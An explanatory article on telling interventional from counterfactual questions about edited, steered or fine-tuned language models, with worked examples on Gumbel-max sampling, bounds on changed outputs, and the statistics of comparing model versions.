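# Interventional and counterfactual questions about modified generative models

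## Background: how a model's output depends on the model, the prompt and chance

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text or images after training on a large collection of existing ones. Its output depends on the model, the prompt (the text a user supplies) and chance. Researchers and developers often change a trained model by correcting a fact, suppressing a behaviour or training it further. The interventional question is what the changed model generates in general. The counterfactual question is what a particular output of the original model would have been if the changed model had produced it from the same random draws. Researchers often conflate these questions, but answering them requires different evidence, because only the counterfactual question holds the random draws fixed.

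### How a language model generates text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Researchers call this score a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. If $\ell_v$ is the logit of token $v$, the probability that $v$ comes next is

$$P(v) = \frac{\exp(\ell_v)}{\sum_{w} \exp(\ell_w)}$$

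where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to one. The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and feeds the longer text back into the model. The loop ends when the draw lands on a special token that marks the end of the output.

The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for", after which "all" has probability 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the model draws "all", it computes new probabilities for what follows "So long and thanks for all", and "the" gets 0.77. Drawing "your" would have led to a different continuation, because every later probability depends on the tokens already in place. With these numbers, two runs of the same model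 on the same prompt agree on the first word only about a third of the time.

Users can adjust how much chance enters. The usual control is the temperature, a number $T$ by which the program divides every logit before applying softmax, as a tutorial from Machine Learning Mastery explains. A low temperature concentrates probability on the leading token and a high one spreads it out. Applied to the textbook's four words, the arithmetic gives:

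| Temperature | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding, which Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024), in *Text Generation*, define as always taking the most probable token. Greedy decoding removes chance, so the model and the prompt alone determine the output, and running a changed model once on the same prompt shows what it would have produced. Most systems do sample, however, and Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, point to evidence that language models perform worse when their output is deterministic. A common compromise is to sample from only the more probable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p (or nucleus)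 sampling keeps the most probable tokens up to a chosen total probability.

Under any of these settings, the model, the prompt and the values of the random draws together determine the text. Researchers call these values the noise.

### Ways of changing a model

Some changes alter the model's weights, the numbers set by training. In weight editing, a researcher rewrites a small part of the weights to alter a specific fact or behaviour. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) describes two well-known methods. ROME replaces a fact by adding the product of a column vector and a row vector to a single matrix in the network's middle layers. MEMIT extends this approach to thousands of facts at once. Fine-tuning goes further and resumes training on new data. In instruction tuning, a common form of fine-tuning, a developer trains a model that has learned to predict text on instructions paired with suitable responses.

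Other methods leave the weights unchanged and alter the activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes while it processes a text. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers added to the activations during generation to push the output towards some behaviour. According to *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026), researchers typically compute it by contrasting examples, such as refusals of harmful requests with helpful answers to harmless ones. Ablation switches off a component of the network by setting its activations to zero or to their average. Concept erasure removes one kind of information, such as grammatical gender. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual technique, which finds the directions in the model's internal space that carry the concept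 and projects the activations onto the rest of that space.

The line between the two groups is not sharp. *Steer2Edit* (2026), for example, converts steering vectors into permanent edits of individual components. The choice of method matters little for the two questions, because all these changes affect the output by altering the logits, and so the probabilities from which the program draws.

### Pearl's three levels

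The vocabulary of interventions and counterfactuals comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who sorted questions about cause and effect into three levels. Pearl's note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* describes each level. Association is about seeing, such as what a doctor can infer about a disease from a symptom. Intervention is about doing, such as whether my headache will go away if I take aspirin. Counterfactuals are about events that have already happened, such as whether my headache would have gone away without the aspirin I took.

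*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) gives an invented medical example in which the three levels yield very different numbers. A quarter of the patients are naturally resistant to a disease. Only resistant patients develop a certain symptom, and nearly all of them do. Doctors usually give a drug to patients with the symptom and withhold it from the others. Every resistant patient who takes the drug survives, and every non-resistant patient who takes it dies. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive.

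On average the drug does harm. If a health official gave it to everybody, only the resistant quarter would survive, whereas 40% would survive if nobody took it. Yet the records alone make the drug look beneficial, because the doctors mostly gave it to the patients it helps: 74% of the patients who took it survived, against 32% of those who did not. The counterfactual question is what share of the patients who went untreated and died would have lived with the drug, and the answer is about 2%.

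To get that last number one needs more than survival rates. One needs a structural causal model, which describes a system as a set of equations plus noise. Each variable $X_i$ has its own equation

$$X_i = f_i(\mathrm{PA}_i, U_i)$$

in which $\mathrm{PA}_i$ stands for the other variables that directly influence it (its "parents") and $U_i$ for noise, meaning whatever comes from outside the system. The model also includes a probability distribution for the noise. All the randomness sits in the noise: give every $U_i$ a value and the equations determine everything else. In the medical example, the noise includes whether a patient has the natural resistance, which nobody observes directly.

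An intervention replaces one equation with another and leaves the noise distribution unchanged. The official's policy replaces the doctors' rule ("prescribe according to the symptom, most of the time") with "prescribe to everyone". A counterfactual uses the same replacement but starts from something that has already happened. It takes three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction.

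1. Infer the noise from what happened. Patients who went untreated and died are mostly non-resistant. The equations put the share of resistant patients among them at about 2%.
2. Apply the change. Replace the doctors' rule so that these patients receive the drug.
3. Recompute the outcome with the inferred noise. The resistant 2% survive and the others die.

The first step separates the two kinds of question. The official's 25% comes from running the new policy on the whole population, with noise in its ordinary proportions, while the 2% comes from running it on the noise that fits a known history. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, describe interventional distributions as forward-looking and counterfactual ones as retrospective.

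*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) describes the same contrast in terms of distributions. Interventional answers are separate distributions, one for each setting of a variable, while counterfactual answers require a joint distribution that links the actual outcome to the alternative outcomes the same noise would have produced. Separate distributions do not generally determine a joint one. Bareinboim and colleagues prove more generally that, for almost all structural causal models, data from one level are not enough to answer every question at the next. In their example of patients who have died, more experiments would not help, because no one can bring those patients back and treat them differently.

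### The two questions about a changed model

A language model is in some ways a much easier case than a hospital. Chatzi and colleagues write the generation loop as a structural causal model with two main equations for each step $i$:

$$D_i = f_D(S_{i-1}), \qquad T_i = f_T(D_i, U_i)$$

Here $S_{i-1}$ is the text so far, including the prompt, $D_i$ is the distribution over next tokens, $U_i$ is the noise for that step and $T_i$ is the resulting token. The function $f_D$ is the neural network, and $f_T$ is the sampler, which draws the token. Ravfogel and colleagues include the network's weights among the variables, so editing the weights counts as an intervention in Pearl's sense.

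Anyone with a copy of the model can compute $f_D$ exactly, which no doctor can do for a patient. A program can also store its random draws and reuse them with a different model. But the model doesn't fully determine $f_T$, because softmax gives only the probability of each token, and many samplers can match those probabilities while turning the same noise into different tokens. As Ravfogel and colleagues point out, the choice of sampler doesn't affect the answers to interventional questions, which depend only on the probabilities. Counterfactual questions require a specific sampler, and both groups use the Gumbel-max rule, which adds random noise to every logit and picks the token with the highest total.

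In one experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues used MEMIT to edit GPT2-XL, an early language model from OpenAI, so that it would place the Louvre in Rome. How often the edited model names Rome is an interventional question. One can answer it by giving the model prompts about the Louvre, sampling a few hundred continuations and counting how many name Rome. The count doesn't use the original model's texts, and each new continuation can use fresh random draws.

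Before the edit, the original model generated the sentence "I visited the Louvre as a part of my trip to Paris." The counterfactual question is what this sentence would have been if the edited model had generated it from the same draws. It may be the same sentence with Rome in place of Paris. It may also still name Paris, because the edit can raise the probability of Rome without ruling out Paris. The same draws led to Paris again for many of the sentences in the experiment. The sentence may also change in places that have nothing to do with the city. If 60 out of 100 fresh continuations name Rome, we learn roughly how often the edited model names Rome, but not whether this particular sentence would have changed.

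The answer to an interventional question is a property of a distribution, such as a rate or an average. The answer to a counterfactual question is a single text if someone recorded the random draws. If only the finished text is available, the draws are uncertain, so the answer is a probability distribution over possible texts.

Chatzi and colleagues illustrate the contrast in a figure with four short, invented outputs, all responding to a question about the model's favourite colour. In the first panel, the answer is blue, followed by the remark that it is the colour of the sea. In the second, the program keeps the text up to "blue" and generates the rest again with new draws. Thanks for asking and a question now replace the remark about the sea. In the third, someone has changed "blue" to "purple", and new draws again produce thanks and a question. The fourth panel also has "purple", but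 the sampler reuses the draws from the first panel, and the text continues with the remark that purple is the colour of lavender.

In the second panel, the model and the text are the same as in the first, but new draws produce a different continuation. The new draws make the output more polite even though the colour is still blue, so comparing only the first and third panels could wrongly suggest that switching to purple made it more polite. The fourth panel uses the same draws as the first, so the difference between sea and lavender comes from the change of colour alone. The same reasoning applies to the Louvre edit, although it changes the model rather than the text. The original output corresponds to the first panel, a fresh sample from the edited model to the third, and a replay to the fourth.

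Researchers sometimes confuse the two questions. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that most "counterfactual" claims about the inner workings of language models are interventional findings in counterfactual wording. In their example, a researcher adds a vector to a model's activations and sees more refusals, which shows the effect of an intervention. Saying that the vector would have made the model refuse a specific harmful request it had complied with is a counterfactual claim, because it concerns a single past event.

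In a pilot study, the same group used language models to classify 185 claims from 50 papers and found that 53.5% were worded more strongly than the method behind them could support. The share falls to 47% when conventional phrases are coded more leniently. The figure is only a loose guide to how often people confuse the two questions here, because the study's top category also included words such as "encodes" and phrases such as "the circuit", which suggest a unique mechanism but need not refer to any particular output.

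### How the distinction reached language models

The method came to language models from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) from rewards. Oberst and Sontag wanted to help doctors judge treatment policies learned by a computer. An average survival rate gives a doctor little to check, so they proposed taking individual patient histories and computing what would probably have happened under the learned policy, and they tried this on a simulation of sepsis care. Earlier work by Buesing and colleagues had applied structural causal models to a grid world in which the result of each action was certain. Patients are less predictable, so Oberst and Sontag needed an assumption about how chance enters each transition from one state of health to the next, and they proposed the Gumbel-max rule.

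Five years later, two groups independently applied the idea to text. Chatzi and colleagues, at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, released their paper in September 2024, and Ravfogel and colleagues, at New York University, ETH Zurich and the University of Copenhagen, released theirs in November. Both papers appeared at conferences in 2025. Chatzi and colleagues control the sampler, so they can save the state of the random number generator while the model runs, change a word in the output and generate the rest again with the same random numbers. Ravfogel and colleagues start from a finished text and a change to the model, and they infer which random draws could have produced the text.

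Later work applies the second approach to texts that no model produced. *Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) takes essays and summaries by students, infers noise that would have led a language model to produce the same words, and reuses that noise with a prompt that requests a different score on one marking criterion. The aim is to show students an improved version that still resembles their own work. Because the students never drew tokens from a probability distribution, the noise here serves as a way to keep the two texts similar.

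## Deciding which question is being asked

A question about a modified model is interventional if two large enough sets of outputs would be sufficient to answer it, one from the original model and one from the modified model, generated with separate random draws. Each output comes with its prompt, but nothing else links outputs across the sets. The question is counterfactual if its answer depends on matching each original output with the one the modified model would have produced from the same draws.

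The test works because, as Ravfogel and colleagues point out, an intervention only lets us sample new outputs that are unrelated to the old ones. More samples give better estimates of rates and averages, but they don't show which new output corresponds to which old one.

| Question | Are two unmatched piles enough? | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Should we release the changed model? | Yes, if the decision depends on how often it does harm | Interventional |
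| How often does the changed model refuse a request? | Yes, and its own pile is enough | Interventional |
| On which prompts did refusals become more common? | Yes, because each output carries its prompt | Interventional |
| Would this harmful answer have occurred under the changed model? | No | Counterfactual |
| Which of last month's outputs would the change have altered? | No | Counterfactual |
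| What share of outputs lost a trait because of the change? | No | Counterfactual |

A release decision is about future outputs, which will use new random draws whichever model is running, while an inquiry into a past incident is about an output that already exists. Joshi and colleagues give an example from safety work, asking whether a particular output would have been harmful if nobody had intervened on the model. They suggest checking whether a question is tied to a specific observation. This check works for most rows of the table but could miss the last one, which refers to no particular output and looks like an ordinary rate.

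### Two rates that leave the matches open

Suppose a trait, such as a needless apology, appears in 30% of the original model's outputs and 40% of the changed model's. These rates are consistent with the change adding an apology to 10% of the outputs and leaving the rest alone, but also with it removing every existing apology and putting new ones in other outputs.

To find the full range, take 100 original outputs with their matches from the changed model, and let $L$ be the number that lost the trait. The known totals then fix every other entry:

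| | Changed output has the trait | Changed output lacks it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original output has the trait | $30 - L$ | $L$ | 30 |
| Original output lacks it | $10 + L$ | $60 - L$ | 70 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

No entry can be negative, so $L$ lies between 0 and 30. The share that lost the trait is therefore anywhere from 0% to 30%, and the share that gained it, $10 + L$, is anywhere from 10% to 40%. Only the difference between the two shares is fixed, at 10 percentage points. In general, if the trait has rate $p$ in the original model and $q$ in the changed one,

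$$\max(q-p,\,0) \le \text{gained} \le \min(q,\,1-p)$$

$$\max(p-q,\,0) \le \text{lost} \le \min(p,\,1-q)$$

Statisticians call these the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. A few hundred samples would leave the two rates uncertain by a few percentage points, but the range from 10% to 40% would remain even if we knew both rates exactly.

The same problem arises with people. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, considers a website that shows some users an old design and others a new one. If half the users click under each design, the new one may affect nobody, or half the users may click only under the new design and the other half only under the old. The share of users lost by switching could therefore be anywhere from zero to half, and Kallus proves that such bounds are the tightest possible without further assumptions. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) explains that randomly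 assigning people to the two designs doesn't narrow the range, because nobody's response to both is ever observed. It also notes that only extreme cases reach the ends of the range, so the true share probably lies inside it.

Dividing the data into groups can narrow the range. Suppose half the prompts ask for medical advice and half for recipes. The trait falls from 60% to 20% on the medical prompts and rises from 0% to 60% on the recipe prompts. The overall rates are still 30% and 40%, but at least 40% of the medical outputs, or 20% of all outputs, must have lost the trait. The share of all outputs that lost it therefore lies between 20% and 30%, rather than between 0% and 30%. The finest grouping by prompt gives each prompt its own group, within which outputs differ only because of the random draws.

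The rates can be even less informative about a single output. In the example without groups, for one of the 30 original outputs that contain an apology, the chance that the changed model would have left the apology out is $L/30$, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, constructs a similar case for a toy model with a yes-or-no prompt and a yes-or-no output. Two assumptions about the noise give the same output probabilities, but the answer would certainly have changed under one and certainly stayed the same under the other.

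### How many outputs the change must have altered

One can also ask what share of outputs the change altered, even by one word. This matters to developers who fix a program's random seed, the number from which it computes its random draws, so that a test gives the same text every time. A model update can break such a test even if the overall quality of the text stays the same.

The answer depends on the matches, but the two distributions set a minimum. Let $p_y$ and $q_y$ be the probabilities that the original and the changed model produce the output $y$. The total variation distance between the models is

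$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y |p_y - q_y| = 1 - \sum_y \min(p_y, q_y)$$

The total variation distance $D$ between the two models' output distributions is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no output in common. Suppose the models produce $y$ with probabilities $p_y$ and $q_y$. However we pair their outputs, both members of a pair can be $y$ at most $\min(p_y, q_y)$ of the time. Summing over all outputs shows that the members of a pair agree at most $1 - D$ of the time, so the change must have altered at least a share $D$ of the outputs.

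Here is an invented example in which each output is a single word naming the city where the Louvre stands:

| | Paris | Rome | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Changed model | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The bottom row adds up to 0.6, so the distance is 0.4 and the change altered at least 40% of the outputs. *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (Daliri, Musco and Suresh, 2024) describes a standard construction that reaches this minimum. The construction keeps an original output $y$ with probability $\min(1, q_y/p_y)$ and otherwise draws a replacement from the outputs that the changed model produces more often than the original does. In the example, it keeps Paris four times out of seven, London half the time and Rome always, and it replaces the outputs it doesn't keep with Rome. The resulting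 outputs have exactly the changed model's probabilities.

Under other matchings, many more outputs change. The original model outputs Paris 70% of the time and the changed model outputs something else only 60% of the time, so both outputs must be Paris in at least 10% of the pairs. The share that changes can therefore be as high as 90%. In the apology example, the distance is 0.1, and the share of outputs that gain or lose an apology is between 10% and 70%.

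Comparing each original output with a fresh output from the changed model doesn't isolate the effect of the change, because independent runs can differ even when the model stays the same. In the Louvre example, the original and fresh outputs would differ 65% of the time, but two independent runs of the original model would also differ 46% of the time.

### When both questions have the same answer

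Greedy decoding is deterministic, so the changed model's single output on a prompt answers both the interventional and the counterfactual question. Beckers, who writes about changed prompts rather than changed weights, regards rerunning the model as uncontroversial in this case. Beckers also defends rerunning it when outputs are sampled, and there Ravfogel and colleagues disagree.

When a compressed model's outputs are easy to match with the original's, comparing them one by one can reveal changes that overall scores miss. Developers compress a model to make it cheaper to run, for instance by storing its weights with fewer digits, and they usually check that its score on standard tests has hardly changed. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found that scores could stay similar despite many "flips", in which right answers became wrong and wrong answers became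 right in about equal numbers.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in 1,707 public evaluations. In 145 of them, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original. Yet in half of those 145, one model was right and the other wrong on more than 7% of the questions. In the most extreme case, a test with 198 questions, 34 answers (17.17%) went from right to wrong and another 34 went from wrong to right. The 68 changed results are remarkable, but the exact tie is not, because equal numbers come about by chance more easily on a short test.

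Finding those flips requires each model's answer to each question, not just the two accuracy figures. On multiple-choice tests, evaluators usually take the option to which the model gives the highest probability. This involves no sampling, so matching the answers by question is enough. If the models had sampled their answers, chance would have caused some of the flips, and running the original model twice would also have produced flips.

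The two questions can also coincide when only one of the models is deterministic. Kallus proves that, where two options really differ, the share of people harmed by switching between them can be determined only if the outcome under at least one option doesn't vary within each group. For language models, this condition holds when one of the models always or never shows a trait on a given prompt. If the original model gives a harmful answer 30% of the time and the changed model never does, every one of those harmful answers would have been harmless under the change. The answer is still nearly determined if the rate falls to 1%, because the change then removed the harm from at least 29 of every 30 harmful answers, however the two models' answers are matched.

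### The word "counterfactual" in interpretability research

Many interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, use "counterfactual" more broadly. Their standard experiment is activation patching. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) explains it with the example of testing whether one component of a language model helps the model choose between "is" and "are".

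1. Run the model on "The managers" and save the component's activation.
2. Run it on "The manager" and record the difference between the logits of "are" and "is".
3. Run it on "The manager" again, but replace the component's activation with the saved one, and see how much the difference changes.

The procedure compares logits, which the model computes without randomness, and never samples a token. Both runs use the same prompt and differ only in the replaced activation.

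Mueller calls an activation counterfactual if the component would not naturally take it on the given prompt. This covers ablations as well as activations copied from another prompt. Some researchers reserve the word for prompts chosen to reverse the correct answer, as "The managers" does here, but Mueller considers that too narrow. The broad usage goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, who held that one event depends causally on another if the first would not have happened without the second. On this view, any experiment that changes a component to see whether the output changes is in some sense counterfactual.

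In the survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), "causal method" generally means a method that uses "counterfactual interventions". Its formula for the effect of a component, however, uses Pearl's notation for an intervention:

$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(z = z_2))$$

Here $m$ is the measured quantity, such as the logit difference, $x$ is the prompt, $z_1$ is the component's natural activation and $z_2$ is the replacement. The mixed vocabulary is still in use. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) calls the second prompt "counterfactual" and interprets the patch as an intervention in Pearl's sense.

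Ravfogel and colleagues use the word "counterfactual" more strictly and place most of this research on Pearl's second level, intervention. They object that it doesn't show what the modified model would have written in place of a particular text that the original model sampled. Many studies change a model and then decode greedily. If the original text was sampled, comparing the two texts mixes the effect of the intervention with the effect of switching to greedy decoding, since even the original model would probably have written something different under greedy decoding.

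A 2026 paper by Joshi and colleagues, including Mueller, also takes a strict view. In one of its examples, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and a researcher asks what the output would have been with an activation taken from "The Colosseum is in". Joshi and colleagues argue that patching carries out the second of Pearl's three steps but lacks the structural model needed for the other two.

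That seems too strict when the outcome is a set of logits. Given the prompt and the weights, the calculation has no noise to infer, so the patched run shows what the logits would have been on that prompt. But the objection holds for sampled text. If a patch raises the probability of "are" from 30% to 40%, the bounds from the apology example apply, and we can't determine from the logits alone whether a particular "is" would have become "are". The objection also holds for general claims, because an average effect over many prompts does not show that the component was necessary on any one of them.

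Mueller's main concern, however, is that even a correct counterfactual can mislead about causes. If Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle and either rock would have broken it, the bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown. Removing one throw at a time would therefore suggest that neither mattered. Networks contain "backup" components that take over when researchers disable other components, so switching off one component may change little even though it was producing the behavior. A similar problem can arise when a developer both fine-tunes a model and adds a steering vector to make it refuse a request. If either change alone is enough to cause a refusal, undoing only one leaves the refusal in place, so the developer has to undo both to see their effect.

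## Estimating what the changed model generates in general

An answer about the changed model in general is an estimated difference with a margin of error. The usual procedure has five steps.

1. Choose the population of prompts the answer should apply to, such as a month of customer questions, and draw a random sample from it.
2. Run the original and the changed model on such prompts with fresh random draws, at the settings that users will have.
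3. Score every output in the same way, for instance by marking whether it contains a needless apology.
4. Subtract the original model's average score from the changed model's and compute the standard error of the difference.
5. Do the same with prompts that have nothing to do with the purpose of the change, to look for side effects.

After the Louvre edit, for example, prompts about the Louvre show whether the edit worked, prompts about the Eiffel Tower show whether it also changed where the model places other Paris landmarks, and requests for recipes show whether it damaged unrelated outputs.

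Step 2 mentions settings because they can determine the result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) fine-tuned two open models on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason in writing before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share grew. A test with reasoning on would have been accurate for that setting but badly misleading about the answers users get when they turn reasoning off to save money.

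The choice of score also matters. In a preliminary run over seven kinds of behaviour, Kaplan found that two had clearly shifted although the overall score had not changed. Selecting the largest of several shifts tends to favour chance fluctuations, so Kaplan wrote new questions for those two behaviours before measuring them again.

### The margin of error

Take the needless apology again, with a rate of 30% in the original model and 40% in the changed one, and suppose we estimate these rates from 500 independent outputs per model. The standard error of the difference is

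$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p) + q(1-q)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.21 + 0.24}{500}} = 0.03$$

or 3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 4 to about 16 points. Halving its width would take four times as many outputs.

One can also work backwards from the difference one wants to detect. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes dividing the number of prompts in a test by the number needed to detect a gap of a given size. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on a prompt and $\delta$ is the gap, the standard formula for the number needed is

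$$N^* = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

for a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the gap. The rise from 30% to 40% needs about 350 prompts. A rise from 30% to 32% needs about 8,400, so a test with 500 prompts would usually miss it, and its silence would not show that the models are equal.

These figures assume that every output is independent of the others. Developers often sample several outputs per prompt, and then it matters how many of the outputs share a prompt. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise that comes from which prompts are in the test from the noise that comes from the random draws. With $N$ prompts, and $K$ outputs per prompt from each model, the squared standard error is

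$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{N}\left(\mathrm{Var}_x[q(x) - p(x)] + \frac{1}{K}\,\mathrm{E}_x[p(x)(1-p(x)) + q(x)(1-q(x))]\right)$$

where $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the two models' rates on prompt $x$. Only the second term shrinks with more outputs per prompt. Suppose the first variance is 0.04 and the second is 0.40, which is compatible with overall rates of 30% and 40%. With 500 prompts and one output each, the standard error is 3 points. With 50 prompts and ten outputs each, it is 4 points, although the number of outputs is the same.

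The formula also assumes that both models answer the same prompts, which usually makes the estimated difference more precise because a question that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other. Wang calculates the effect for HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems, and two models that solve about half of them. With different problems for each model and one attempt per problem, a gap must be at least 11 points to be statistically significant. Either using the same problems or averaging over many attempts lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

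However, pairing by prompt can make the estimate less precise. In the earlier example, apologies fell from 60% to 20% on medical prompts and rose from 0% to 60% on recipes, so the two models apologized most on different kinds of prompts. Pairing there raises the variance of the difference from 0.45 to 0.57.

Kaplan wrote 30 questions for each of two behaviours, with six paraphrases of each question. Paraphrases of the same question are not independent, so Kaplan computed the errors from 30 questions per behaviour rather than 180. Kaplan also compared two samples from the same unchanged model, which should differ only by chance. If they differ by more than the stated error, the error estimate is wrong.

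### Errors that more outputs do not remove

Changing a model can affect which of its outputs are included in a calculation. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, studied prompts that contradict a fact the model has memorised. They measured how often the model followed the prompt, as a share of the outputs that clearly gave either the prompt's answer or the memorised one. Steering the model away from the prompt also produced more outputs that gave neither answer clearly, which the calculation excluded.

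Suppose that out of 100 outputs, 40 follow the prompt, 40 follow memory and 20 are unclear. After steering, the numbers are 20, 20 and 60. Among clear outputs, the share that follows the prompt is still 50%, even though the model now follows the prompt half as often. When Gupta and Gupta instead divided by the number of questions in a set fixed before steering, one estimated effect went from −4.0 to −16.2 points. They recommend using this fixed denominator and reporting the unclear outputs separately.

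The scorer can introduce errors too, particularly when it is another language model. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases largely cancel because the same judge rates both models. But they cancel only if the judge makes the same mistakes on both, which Gupta and Gupta give some reason to doubt. Their automatic word-matching score agreed with a language-model judge on 73% of outputs from trained models but on only 58% of outputs under steering, where the text often mentioned an answer without committing to it. It seems wise to check some outputs from each model by hand.

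A finding of "no significant side effect" should also come with a margin of error. At a steering strength they considered safe, Gupta and Gupta saw accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fall from 42.3% to 40.0% on 1,000 questions, or about one standard error. That result is compatible with no change, but also with a fall of 6 or 7 points. Kaplan's method therefore includes reporting how large a shift the test could have missed.

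### Reading probabilities instead of sampling

Sampling is sometimes unnecessary. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* that when a model can only answer with one of two tokens, its probabilities for those tokens give the average difference in scores exactly. The same is true of any answer that fits in one token. To find how often the edited model completes "The Louvre is in the city of" with "Rome", we can read off the probability of "Rome" after applying the temperature and any top-k or top-p cutoff. This removes the noise from random draws and leaves only the variation between prompts.

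The method does not suit a trait such as a needless apology, which can appear anywhere in a long text and in many different words. Computing the probability of such an apology would require adding up the probabilities of all the texts that contain one.

It can still help with the scoring. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, used a language model as a judge to rate outputs from 1 to 4. They computed the average rating from the judge's probabilities for the four numbers instead of sampling a rating, so the scoring added no random noise.

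### Sharing random draws between the models

When sampling is unavoidable, giving both models the same random draws can reduce the number of outputs needed to compare them. Corvelo Benz and colleagues do this with the Gumbel-max rule. Each model still produces every output with its usual probability, so the expected difference between their average scores stays the same. But if draws that raise one model's score also tend to raise the other's, some of the random variation cancels when we subtract one score from the other.

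For a given prompt, let $R$ be the original model's score and $R'$ the changed model's. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{separate}}(R' - R) = \mathrm{Var}_{\text{shared}}(R' - R) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{shared}}(R, R')$$

so sharing draws helps whenever the scores have a positive covariance, and it hurts if the covariance is negative.

In the apology example, assume for simplicity that every prompt is equally likely to produce an apology from a given model. With separate draws, both outputs contain an apology in $0.3 \times 0.4 = 12\%$ of pairs. Suppose that with shared draws both do so in 27% of pairs. The covariance is then $0.27 - 0.12 = 0.15$, and the variance per pair falls from 0.45 to $0.45 - 2 \times 0.15 = 0.15$. With shared draws, 167 pairs therefore give the same standard error of 3 points as 500 separately drawn outputs per model. With all 500 pairs, the interval would narrow to between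 about 7 and 13 points.

The pairs also seem to show that the change removed an apology from 3% of outputs and added one to 13%. Those two percentages depend on the sampler, but the 10-point difference between them doesn't. Shared draws are therefore safe to use for an interventional question, even if nobody accepts the pairs as counterfactuals.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues also state the identity for randomly chosen prompts, but that version needs a correction because the covariance must be the average covariance within a prompt. For example, two copies of a model that always gives the same answer to a given prompt have perfectly correlated scores across prompts, but sharing draws cannot make comparing them more precise. Their two results about when sharing helps still hold after this correction.

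The first result covers models that answer every prompt with one of two tokens, both with nonzero probability. Sharing draws then always reduces the variance if the sampler satisfies counterfactual stability, meaning that it replaces an observed token with another only if the change to the model multiplied the other token's probability by a larger factor than the observed token's. The second result covers one-token answers from a larger vocabulary, with a single correct token. Under the Gumbel-max rule, sharing draws is guaranteed to reduce the variance if the two models' probabilities are close enough, but the proof does not give a usable figure for how close they must be.

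Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested the idea on MMLU, GSM8K's school mathematics problems and HumanEval. They compared Llama models of different sizes and compressed versions of the largest, having each model answer each question ten times. On MMLU's college computer science questions, comparing the models with 1 and 3 billion parameters took 40% fewer samples for the same accuracy. The saving reached 75% for more similar models and was essentially zero for very different ones.

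The 75% is a best case. Among eight Qwen models, sharing draws saved at least 10% of the samples for about 40% of pairs on MMLU, 61% on GSM8K and 32% on HumanEval. The savings on MMLU also have limited practical value, because when a model answers with a single letter, the result can be calculated exactly from its probabilities.

Still, the method needs no computation beyond running both models with the same random seed, and the models only have to share a vocabulary. Lightly edited or steered models are promising cases because they keep the original's vocabulary and often have similar probabilities. Wang calls fixing the seed brittle because it works only on the exact same model, but the results from Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest that the benefit fades gradually as the models become less similar.

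### When shared draws change a ranking

Developers often compare models by win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's output to the other's. Sharing random draws between the models can change the win rate even with unlimited data, because the win rate depends on which outputs are paired.

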